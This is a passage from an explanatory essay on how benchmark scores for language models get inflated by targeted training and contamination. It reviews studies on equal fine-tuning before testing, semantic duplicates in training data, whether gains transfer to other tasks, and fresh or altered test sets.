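The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 math problems may well teach a model some mathematics as well as how to lay out an answer. If so, the newer models really were better at word problems at release, and the experiment shows only that older models could catch up when given the same training.

The newer models were therefore better at solving word problems, but it was mostly wrong to take the 19 points as a sign that developers had become much better at turning compute into general ability. The researchers measured how far the newer models had raised the best score available at each level of compute, and fine-tuning every model cut that improvement to about a sixth of its original size. Some of the practical progress was still real. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which had used a similar amount of pretraining compute, and a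 smaller model is much cheaper to run.

Giving all test-takers the same practice can also ruin a test, as the lesson did in Koretz's vocabulary example. The method worked here because the practice data was meant to teach the task rather than the answers, and because models with more compute still scored higher afterwards.

It also needs practice data that suits the test. The researchers tried the same fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks without adapting the practice data, and the newer models' lead shrank on all five, but by very different amounts:

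| Benchmark | Share of the lead that disappeared | Lead that remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | Nearly all | 0.2 points or less, not significant |
| MuSR (reasoning) | Nearly all | 0.2 points or less, not significant |
| BBH (reasoning) | 40% | 1.5 points, not significant |
| MATH Level 5 (hard math problems) | 33% | More than 1 point, significant |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 19% | 2.4 points, significant |

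The GPQA result is further evidence that contamination isn't the main explanation, because GPQA's creators restrict access to the questions. But the scores on these benchmarks were closer together than on GSM8K, which makes any real difference harder to detect.

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the newer models' remaining lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. This supports their explanation that the practice data matched the test poorly, but the newer models may also have been somewhat better.

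Providing suitable practice may become harder. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a way to compare a sample of documents with benchmark questions, train a classifier on the results, and use it to rank an entire pool of pretraining data. A developer who does this targets benchmarks throughout pretraining, and a short round of fine-tuning may not give other models the same advantage.

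Data that nobody describes as benchmark data can have a similar effect. In a competition to build the best pretraining dataset, the winning entry used a popular post-training dataset as its example of good text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that "higher quality" data often works better partly because more of it resembles the tests.

The method corrects for exposure to a task whether or not the developer intended it. Qwen 1.5's developer deliberately included instruction data. Llama 2's training data came mostly from the web and probably contained some test-like text by accident. The training data for Pythia, an older family, probably contained very little of either. On raw scores, Qwen 1.5 looked like the best family, and every Pythia model did no better than guessing. After fine-tuning, all three families had about the same accuracy for the same compute. Equal preparation can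 therefore show that a lead depended on exposure to the task, but not whether the developer intended that exposure.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models score no better than chance on it but scores rise sharply past a certain model size. Emergence worries people because tests on small models may not predict what larger ones can do.

On MMLU, the older models in the study scored near chance until about 10²² operations of pretraining compute, roughly the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they began to improve with about one-seventeenth as much compute, at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters.

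The rise also became smoother. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards. The same happened with GSM8K. Many small models seem to have been able to answer some of the questions, but not in the test's format, so their gradual improvement didn't show up in their scores.

Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed a different explanation, that abilities seem to emerge because benchmarks mark each answer as either right or wrong. If so, the jump should disappear when a model gets partial credit for the probability it assigns to the right answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried a scoring rule of this kind on MMLU, and the sharp improvement remained, though cloze scoring did smooth it out.

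So a developer could forecast a large model's MMLU score from much smaller models, as long as the developer prepares the models first. The jump is still real for someone who uses the models as released. A few question-answering tests also cannot show that every sudden improvement has the same cause.

### Do benchmarks agree on which model is better?

Different benchmarks often rank the same models differently, even when they are meant to test the same skill. Unequal preparation could explain much of this disagreement. In the first study, giving every model the same preparation changed ranks on GSM8K by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one model moved 21 places.

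Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested the idea on 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned every model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then compared the benchmarks' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

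The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means the share of model pairs for which two benchmarks agreed on the better model rose from about 76% to about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Tau between the two math benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. NQ-Open, a question-answering test that had disagreed with almost every other benchmark, went from an average tau of 0.23 to 0.74.

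The models' scores also became simpler to summarize. Before fine-tuning, a single scale accounted for 70% of the variation across all the benchmarks, and afterwards it accounted for 86%. Within the Qwen family, the figure rose from 74% to 93%. Models with more pretraining compute tend to score higher on this scale.

Fine-tuning might create this agreement artificially by making the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each base model, without fine-tuning, predicted text written in 2025, after the model's release. The resulting ranking was close to the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. The check failed for instruction-tuned models, where tau averaged only 0.51, but instruction tuning tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

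Two choices may have made the method look better than it is. The researchers left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example because more than a fifth of the models did not improve, so the sample lacks some of the cases where equal preparation works worst. The models also range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and rankings easily agree that a very large model beats a very small one. Choosing between two models of similar size is harder, and an average over all pairs is weak evidence of how well the method does this.

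When all developers bend a rule equally, their models' ranking may be more trustworthy than their scores. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, van Gemert (2026) deliberately used test results to choose training settings, which breaks a basic rule of machine learning. Scores rose slightly, but the models stayed in almost the same order. The tasks were small, such as classifying tiny images, so the finding may not carry over to large language models.

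### Reasoning models

Many researchers have fine-tuned a base model to reason through math problems and reported a large improvement. The first study's method is hard to apply here because the result depends so much on the practice data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset.

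They therefore developed a method that needs almost no practice data. They first train the model by reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer, so that it learns the format. The model then attempts each benchmark question 32 times without seeing the correct answer. They treat its most common answer as correct and reward the attempts that match it.

Wang and Heckel checked whether models gain an unfair advantage from practising on the test questions without the answers. They prepared several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, and the scores on the two halves were almost the same.

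One study gave the same preparation to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to a range of reasoning models that other researchers had built from it. According to the papers that introduced them, these variants beat the base model by 27 points on average. After equal preparation, the difference almost vanished, and several of the variants did worse than the base model.

In another case, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500, while a version trained for reasoning went from 50.0% to 46.3%. The gap shrank from 49 points to 6.

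The method provides only one correct answer, so it can hardly have taught the base models much mathematics. They must already have been able to solve many of these problems. The case for familiarity is therefore stronger here than for GSM8K, because the GSM8K practice data contained hundreds of thousands of problems.

The scores before and after preparation aren't fully comparable, though. The earlier scores come from other papers and the later ones from Wang and Heckel's own tests, which limited each response to 3,072 tokens. That limit could lower the scores of models that reason at length, and the different test conditions may explain why the trained Llama model's score fell.

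DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead over the base model. It was trained on the output of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel think this kind of training can add reasoning ability that a little practice cannot. All of these variants came from work aimed at mathematical reasoning, but only some kept their gains.

Preparation also matters on tests that developers have not targeted. On a benchmark where models diagnose patients from their medical records, a little preparation raised the score of MedGemma, a small medical model, from 69.4% to 86%. An evaluator who tested only the released version would have seriously underestimated what it could do.

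Majority voting can also fail badly. One small model trained on this benchmark without the first stage learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. If every attempt gives the same answer, that answer always wins the vote and earns the reward.

The method is also poorly suited to writing code, because correct programs can look very different, so there is no single answer to vote on. Wang and Heckel leave agents, models that carry out a task over many steps, to future work. Anyone evaluating agents would probably have to equalize the harness as well as the training.

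### Potential and performance

The most recent models in the first study date from mid-2024, the largest model in the follow-up has 14 billion parameters, and the reasoning models are smaller still. All of them have public weights, so anyone can fine-tune them. Outsiders often cannot fine-tune commercial models, whose scores get the most attention.

The amount of computing required is another obstacle. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on high-end chips, compared with about 400 hours for running the tests. On GSM8K, Wang and Heckel found that evaluating one small model took 32 times as much computing with supervised fine-tuning, and 6.6 times as much with their own method. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators would need fewer benchmarks if the rankings agreed. Many newer benchmarks also don't come with training data.

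A score after preparation also differs from an ordinary score because it measures the model's potential. A company needs to know that potential if it plans to fine-tune the model on its own data, and so does a safety evaluator if someone might fine-tune it to do harm. But a person who uses a chatbot as released doesn't benefit from what it could have learned, so for them a model that already handles the format really is better than one that would need more training first.

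In the first version of their follow-up paper, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) recommended making equal preparation a default part of benchmarking. In the published version, they present it as a complement to testing models as released.

Hardt does not want to abandon benchmarks and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept test sets locked away. Instead, they put them online and competed on them for years, and the field advanced anyway. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine summed up Hardt's view by calling benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

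Hardt and his colleagues assume that nobody can reliably detect, forbid or discourage training on the test task, so they propose that evaluators correct for it by giving every model the same preparation. They argue that if a company doesn't let outsiders fine-tune its model, the company is at fault, not the method. That is a fair complaint, but outsiders still can't adjust the scores of a closed model.

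## How far do gains from targeted training carry over to other tasks?

Preparing models equally for a benchmark can show that one model's lead came mostly from practice, but not how much the practice helped on other tasks. To measure that, researchers have trained models to do well on a benchmark and then tested them on other tasks. Because they ran the training, they know what went into it, which outsiders rarely know about a commercial model.

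Experiments that measure how training for one test affects scores on another are the best evidence of how much of the benefit is general and how much is specific to the first test. The result depends heavily on how much the two tests differ.

### New questions from the same benchmark

Developers usually remove test questions from training data by searching for matching strings of text. This misses reworded questions and different exercises with the same solution. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues call these items semantic duplicates in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). By their definition, a model that learns to solve the training item can also solve the test item, even if the two share hardly any words. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The researchers found another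 function in a training set that does the same job in a different way.

Researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose makers publish its data. The search covered all the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. A program turned each document and test question into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers collected the closest matches for each question. A language model then judged which matches were real duplicates.

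Every MBPP question had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a test of competitive programming. The best of the usual filters removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed only 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. The researchers also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had reported results on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error.

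The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds, because every programmer learns to flatten a list, so any large collection of code will contain examples.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

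| Training data | Score before | Practised half | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | True Detective: 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | True Detective: 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | ARC Challenge: 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | ARC Challenge: 50.1, 49.3 |
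| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | HumanEval: 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | HumanEval: 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, the model did as well on the half of the questions it had not practised as on the half it had practised. It must have learned how to handle MuSR problems in general, because memorized answers would have helped only on the practised half. A held-out set from the same source would have failed to reveal the inflation, just as the second version of the schoolchildren's official test did.

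Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that a gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They acknowledge that their evidence for the lack of transfer to related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on True Detective, where guessing would give about 24%, so its reasoning could have improved somewhat without changing the score. ARC Challenge consists of science questions, and there is little reason to expect training on logic puzzles to help with those.

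MBPP and HumanEval are a much better match, since both consist of short Python exercises, and here the gain did carry over. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP questions raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, more than it raised the MBPP score. Training on exact copies of the same questions gave no such benefit. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, the researchers guess that their duplicates were varied enough to force the model to generalize.

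The researchers also fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate training documents closest to each benchmark. Scores on MuSR and MBPP barely changed, and the ZebraLogic score fell by 14 points. They conclude that similarity of topic isn't enough to raise scores. For MuSR, though, even the closest documents weren't very close, and a manual check found nothing resembling a MuSR problem.

A model in ordinary training sees duplicates mixed in with a lot of other text. To imitate this, the researchers trained three base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of those examples replaced by semantic duplicates of half of MuSR. All three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half when trained with the duplicates than without them. For Olmo 3, part of that difference arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse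 late in training.

This experiment used four duplicates of each question per 10,000 examples, the rate the researchers estimated for MBPP. That rate is probably too high for a benchmark of unusual problems. Olmo 3's post-training data and the sample of its pretraining data contained no duplicates of MuSR.

### Practice problems that resemble the test

Lookalike data doesn't have to match any particular test question. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, compared the effect of such data with that of training on the test itself, using models of several sizes. To measure the damage they defined an Inflation Score. It requires a held-out set that tests the same capability as the benchmark, and it measures how much the added data widens the gap between the two scores:

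Inflation Score = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

B is accuracy on the benchmark and H is accuracy on the held-out set. The subscript 1 marks the model trained with the extra data, and 0 marks the same model trained without it.

Suppose a model without extra data gets 40% on the benchmark and 38% on the held-out set. With lookalike data it gets 65% and 46%. The gap grows from 2 points to 19, so the Inflation Score is 17. The benchmark gain is 25 points, of which 8 carry over to the held-out set.

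Another copy of the model, trained on the test questions, might get 60% on the test and 41% on the held-out set. Its Inflation Score is also 17, but only 3 points of its 20-point gain carried over. The Inflation Score corresponds to T, the test-specific part of a gain, so two models can have the same score even if one has learned much more than the other. The score is also only reliable if the held-out set is a fair match for the test. If the held-out questions are harder, the gap may widen because the model improved on the easier test questions first.

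Thankaraj and colleagues found that lookalike data can inflate a benchmark score as much as training on the test set, so a developer can remove every test question from its data and still get a score that is just as misleading. They also created Factory-GSM, a version of GSM8K that keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting of the story. The models trained on lookalike data did substantially worse on it. A model that had learned the arithmetic properly should have handled a new setting, so these models had probably learned something about GSM8K's style of question instead.

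Comparing embeddings was a poor way to find the responsible data, and comparing gradients was better but still imperfect. A gradient is the change that a training example would make to the model's weights, so training on two texts with similar gradients changes the model in similar ways, even if the texts don't look alike. Similar patterns appeared in an audit of 46 models with public weights.

These results seem to conflict with the HumanEval result, although both involve training on problems like the test. The variety of the training data may explain the difference. A model trained on many thousands of problems written to one template can learn the template, while a model trained on a more varied set has less to gain from any single shortcut. Neither experiment directly varied how diverse the data was, so this explanation remains a guess.

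### Other work on the same code

In SWE-bench Verified, 46% of the problems come from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. If training for SWE-bench makes a model better at programming, it should also help with other work on Django's code. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. Most of them work at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. JetBrains' *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* describes the study as a workshop paper presented alongside the ICML conference in July 2026.

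The researchers built three tests from Django's methods, which are named blocks of code that each do one job. In the first test, the model writes a method from a description. In the second, it gets the first half of a method and writes the rest. In the third, it gets an error report and a file with one broken method, which it must find and fix. Each test has 359 cases, and Django's own automatic checks determine whether the code works. The researchers also used 341 recent programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench collection.

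They tested seven public models that other groups had trained on trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a model fixing software problems like those in SWE-bench. Four of the seven came from the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The table shows their average change in percentage points, next to the change for DeepSWE-Preview, which came from Qwen3-32B:

| Test | Four models built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | DeepSWE-Preview |
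|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +30.5 | +19.2 |
| Writing a Django method | +3.3 | +0.3 |
| Completing a Django method | −5.2 | +0.8 |
| Repairing a Django method | −13.2 | +4.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | −1.2 | −0.9 |

Across all seven models, scores on the four tests other than SWE-bench fell 18 times and rose 10 times. A 30-point gain on SWE-bench Verified therefore came with almost no improvement on other programming tasks, even tasks from the same code.

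Shibaev and colleagues describe this as an absence of transfer, but the changes follow a pattern. Six of the seven models got better at writing methods, six got worse at completing them, and six got worse at repairing them. With 359 cases, a 3-point gain for any one model could easily be chance. The models also all took the same test, so their results are not independent, and six small gains are suggestive at best.

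The drop in repair is surprising because SWE-bench also tests bug fixing. The likely reason is the harness, which lets a model on SWE-bench search through the project, run code and correct itself over many steps. The researchers left it out of the Django tests to isolate the effect of training on the model, so the model had to reply with a finished method straight away. OpenHands LM, whose repair score fell from 47.4% to 13.9%, sometimes ignored the instructions altogether. Someone who used these models inside the harness they had trained for might never notice the loss.

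The researchers then fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, separately on each Django task, using 3,180 training examples per task. All six fine-tuned models improved on the task they were trained on, by between 5 and 23 points. On the remaining tests, scores fell 13 times and rose 5 times. After training on completing methods, the larger model's score on that task rose from 60.2% to 74.7%, but its score on repairing methods fell from 47.4% to 24.5%.

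In this experiment, most of the gain did not carry over to other tasks, even though the code, the programming language and the marking stayed the same and only the form of the task changed. However, both models that practised repair also got better at writing methods, by 2.8 and 5.0 points, which makes sense because repairing a method involves writing out a correct one. The researchers used one reasonable training recipe and did not try to perfect it, so a more careful one might have done less harm to the other tasks.

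### From mathematics and games to other subjects

The evidence for wide transfer comes mostly from reinforcement learning. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems in two ways. One version learned by supervised fine-tuning to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. They tested both versions on four math benchmarks, four benchmarks of other reasoning (science, code, planning and medicine) and four that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation.

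| Average score | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning, without the planning test | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper reports that the reinforcement-learning model averaged 60.0 on other reasoning tasks, but the four individual scores average 51.0. On ACPBench, a planning test, the base model scored 10.7% and both trained models scored more than 65%. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have taught the models that much about planning, and the base model was probably failing to answer in the required format.

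Without that test, imitation barely raised scores on other reasoning tasks, while reinforcement learning raised them by almost 10 points. Imitation also cut scores on the less demanding tasks by more than half. Both versions were trained on the same problems and improved by similar amounts in mathematics, so it was impossible to predict from the math scores alone how differently they would do elsewhere.

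Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 20 models released by other groups. They attribute it to reinforcement learning changing a model less than imitation does. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of the answers the model already gives, while imitation pulls it toward somebody else's wording. Their measurements of output probabilities fit this explanation, but a measure of how far the model's internal activity had moved fits less well. On tasks that need little reasoning, that measure was almost the same for both versions (38.2 for imitation and 36.9 for reinforcement learning), even though one had lost half its score and the other had improved.

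Training on games gives similar results. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on simple games such as Snake improved a model's performance in mathematics. Training the model to imitate the same Snake data lowered its scores by 9.7% in mathematics and 12.7% in geometry. Different games helped with different topics, and a game about rotating objects helped most with angles and lengths.

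In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built more than 100 generators of puzzles with checkable answers. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on one category at a time and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 points. But scores on ARC-style puzzles fell by about 2 points after training on either algebra or games.

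Scores on established benchmarks rose much less. After practice on the math puzzles, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark and 0.5 on GSM8K, while a Llama model of the same size gained 1.1 and 0.5. The GSM8K prompts included eight worked examples and the MATH prompts had none, so part of the Qwen model's gain on MATH may have come from learning to lay out its answers. Both models practiced on the same puzzles, so the difference between their MATH gains also shows how much transfer depends on the starting model.

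In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the least encouraging results on transfer from reinforcement learning. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one in mathematics, one in code, and one in knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, finance and medicine. None of the three improved significantly on the other two areas taken together. The model trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere.

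Those averages combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. Training on mathematics helped with code, but scores on law, medicine and finance fell. The model trained on knowledge-heavy questions improved at mathematics but got worse at the subject it was trained on. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of reasoning involved. Mathematics and code both proceed by exact steps, while legal and medical questions may have little in common beyond requiring knowledge.

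They present all their variations as failures to generalize, but one did transfer a little. When they trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere, and both gains were statistically significant. Some of the losses they report in existing models are hard to interpret. One finance model's score on PubMedQA, a test whose answers are yes, no or maybe, fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. Random guessing would score far higher than either, so the score must mostly reflect whether the model answered in the expected form.

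Mathematics training may have helped so much more in Huan and colleagues' experiment because their model had only been through pretraining. It had the most to gain from learning to reason at length and finish with a clear answer, which helps on almost any test. Hu and colleagues' main model had already learned this by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, so what remained to learn was more specific to mathematics. If this explanation is right, some of the transfer from reinforcement learning is a gain that a model can make only once. However, the models also differed almost tenfold in size, which could explain some of the difference, and nobody has run the comparison with everything else held constant.

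### What decides whether a gain transfers

The training method clearly matters, but it doesn't by itself determine how far gains carry over. Imitation produced the gain on HumanEval, and the distilled DeepSeek model that kept its lead under equal preparation had also learned by imitation. Of the seven SWE-bench models, only DeepSWE-Preview, trained with reinforcement learning, improved on more of the other tests than it got worse on. That is weak evidence because it comes from one model with a different starting point, though it is consistent with the other results.

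The similarity between tasks also matters, but it is hard to judge from appearances. Gains carried over from Snake to geometry but not from SWE-bench to repairing a Django method, although the second pair seems much more alike. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports a similar result for models that act in simulated worlds. Reinforcement learning on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped more with a simulated science laboratory than training in a more realistic household simulation did. Training carried over better when the environment gave the model a lot of information to track and required it to plan. Letting the model think step by step during training also protected its performance on other tasks, even when it didn't raise the score on the training task.

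Transfer also works better in some directions than in others. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers all 12 ways of training on one of four domains and testing on another. For each pair, it calculates a minimum accuracy that the trained model should reach and compares it with the minimum for the base model. The minimum rose in nine of the 12 pairs. Training on mathematics raised it in every other domain, with the largest increase, 25.9 points, in general reasoning. Training on SQL, a language for querying databases, slightly lowered the minimum for mathematics. Actual accuracy could have changed by more or less than these minimums did.

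The earlier experiment on matching pretraining data to benchmarks is good evidence that broad data helps. *Benchmark Shadows* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that data aligned with benchmarks raises narrow scores while limiting a model's wider development. Its controlled experiment doesn't establish this, because none of the training data was aimed at a benchmark. The experiment compared a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on broad data with versions that spent the first half of training on narrower data. One version used a tenth of the documents ten times each, and another used documents rewritten in simpler, more common words.

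They also report no task scores for these models, only statistics about the weights. They count the share of weight matrices for which a measure called alpha falls between 2 and 6, which they take as a sign of healthy training. At the end of training, the share was 78.6% with broad data, 81.3% with repeated data and 77.2% with simplified data. Changing how fast the model learned, but not the data, moved the share to 61.2%. So narrowing the data had a small effect even on their own measure, and the share was higher with repeated data than with broad data.

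The evidence on model size is mixed, but two studies suggest that larger models' scores could be more inflated. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into the pretraining data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. Scores rose with both the number of copies and model size. Hu and colleagues found that, within a family of models, gains in the practised domain grew faster with size than gains elsewhere.

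Larger models, however, seem to lose less of their existing ability. The 7-billion-parameter version of SWE-agent-LM fell from 52.9% to 5.9% at writing Django methods, while the 32-billion-parameter version improved by 2.5 points. When Shibaev and colleagues trained models to complete methods, the smaller one lost 33 points at writing them and the larger one gained 2. In both cases, training had made the small model favor one form of answer so strongly that it had trouble giving any other.

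### From small models to the frontier

The largest models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters, and most have 14 billion or fewer. The leading commercial models have had far more training, and differences in how they are trained probably matter more than differences in size. Experimenters typically train one model on one dataset, while large developers train on many kinds of task together, check the results on many tests, and can discard a version that has become worse at ordinary conversation. The worst side effects here, such as the collapse in Huan and colleagues' imitation model, would therefore be unlikely to remain in a released model.

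Large developers also have less to gain from teaching a model how to answer. Much of the improvement in small models, on the targeted test and on others, came from learning to follow a format or to reason before answering, which leading models can already do. This removes one source of inflated scores, but also one of the main ways training on mathematics improved results on other tasks.

Of these findings, soft contamination is the most likely to apply to frontier models. Spiesberger and colleagues expect larger training sets to contain more semantic duplicates, especially now that developers use models to rewrite text on a large scale. They could find the duplicates in Olmo 3 only because its developers publish their training data, so the finding is no reason to think worse of Olmo 3 than of its closed competitors. They also warn against reading their results as a debunking of AI progress,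 since they think benchmark gains mix real improvement with inflation.

They take seriously the objection that transfer to very different tasks may not be necessary. If a developer trains on nearly every common kind of task, few tasks will differ much from those the model has practised, and shallow generalization might be enough for most users. They answer that developers should say openly if this is their approach, and that handling tasks that fall between known ones may still not equal the ability to handle new ones. The Django results also suggest that changing a task's form can be enough to lose a gain, in which case a developer would have to cover many more cases than a list of subjects implies.

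The small-model experiments are therefore good evidence that a large targeted gain can be narrow, and that reinforcement learning sometimes produces gains that carry over to surprisingly different tasks. We can't use them to work out how much to discount a commercial model's score. To measure that, a developer would have to train a large model with and without the data aimed at a benchmark, and publish both sets of results on a wide range of other tests.

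## Can altered or fresh tests reveal a targeted gain?

Outsiders can rarely run training experiments on a commercial model, but they can write new tests for it. The basic method is to give the model a familiar benchmark and a new version of about the same difficulty, then measure how far its score drops on the new one. The new version can be fresh, with new questions written by the same procedure as the originals, or altered, with some details of the original questions changed.

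### Why a drop proves little by itself

Suppose model A scores 80% on the familiar test and 68% on a fresh one. The 12-point drop could mean that the familiar score was inflated or that the new questions are harder. If the new questions are hard enough to lower any model's score by 12 points, A's original score was not inflated.

A second model helps. Suppose model B goes from 74% to 70%.

| Difficulty of the fresh test | Inflation in A's familiar score | Inflation in B's familiar score | Difference |
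|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the familiar test | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 points harder | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 points easier | 14 | 6 | 8 |

We don't know which row is correct, but in all of them A's score is inflated by 8 points more than B's. The best comparison model is one that cannot have prepared, for instance because its training ended before the benchmark came out. Its drop estimates how much harder the new version is. If A and B had prepared equally, their drops would match and the comparison would not reveal the preparation.

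The calculation assumes that harder questions lower every model's score by the same number of points, which is often false. If the new version makes every model miss a tenth of the questions it would otherwise get right, a model at 90% loses 9 points and a model at 40% loses 4. The 8-point difference could also be due to chance. If the four results are independent and each test has 100 questions, the difference between two drops has a standard error of almost 9 points at these scores. With 1,000 questions per test, the standard error is under 3 points.

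A difference too large for luck still has several possible causes, and they lead to different patterns:

| Reason for the high familiar score | New questions in the same format | Old task with a changed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorized test items | Score falls | Score falls, and the model may give the old answer |
| The model knows the format | Score holds | Score holds |
| The developer trained on lookalike data | Score mostly holds | Score falls if the practice was too uniform |
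| The ability is real but brittle, so small changes upset it | Score mostly holds | Score falls |

These are only tendencies. A model whose score holds up on fresh questions may still have trained on the test, as the MuSR experiment with Olmo 3 showed.

### Levels and rankings

In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had been competing on for years. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in almost the same order, as Koyejo recounts. The old scores were therefore usually enough to pick the better of two models, but they were a poor guide to how accurate either would be on new images.

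Drops of similar size suggest that the new images were harder, though equal inflation in every model would look the same.

The results were less even in grade-school mathematics. In 2024, Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of new problems modelled on GSM8K. Some models scored several points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while others scored almost the same. Extra difficulty alone would not easily explain such uneven drops among models with similar GSM8K scores, so some of those scores were probably more inflated than others.

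Koyejo warns against treating the ImageNet result as a general law. The result shows that models can keep their ranking on a fresh, harder sample of the same task, but the ranking itself can be wrong if some developers train toward a test much more than others do. ARC Prize can similarly compare scores on its public and semi-private puzzles.

### Changing a familiar coding task

Agents are harder to test this way because each task takes a long time to write. To save effort, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo built MaxxBench, released in October 2026, by altering tasks from an existing benchmark called DeepSWE. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 long programming tasks written from scratch to limit contamination. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the reference solutions and automatic checks to match. Many agents scored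 much lower on the altered tasks.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two Chinese models, with four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

They take this as a sign that leading models may overfit to specific benchmarks. That may be true, but the two drops differ by only 2.5 points, or about two tasks out of 89, which could easily be luck. The drops were also almost equal in proportion to the original scores, with DeepSeek keeping 82% of its score and Kimi 81%, and Kimi stayed ahead. Both models may have overfit equally, or the altered tasks may be harder for every model. Testing a model that could not have trained on DeepSWE would help separate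 these explanations, but the replication did not include one.

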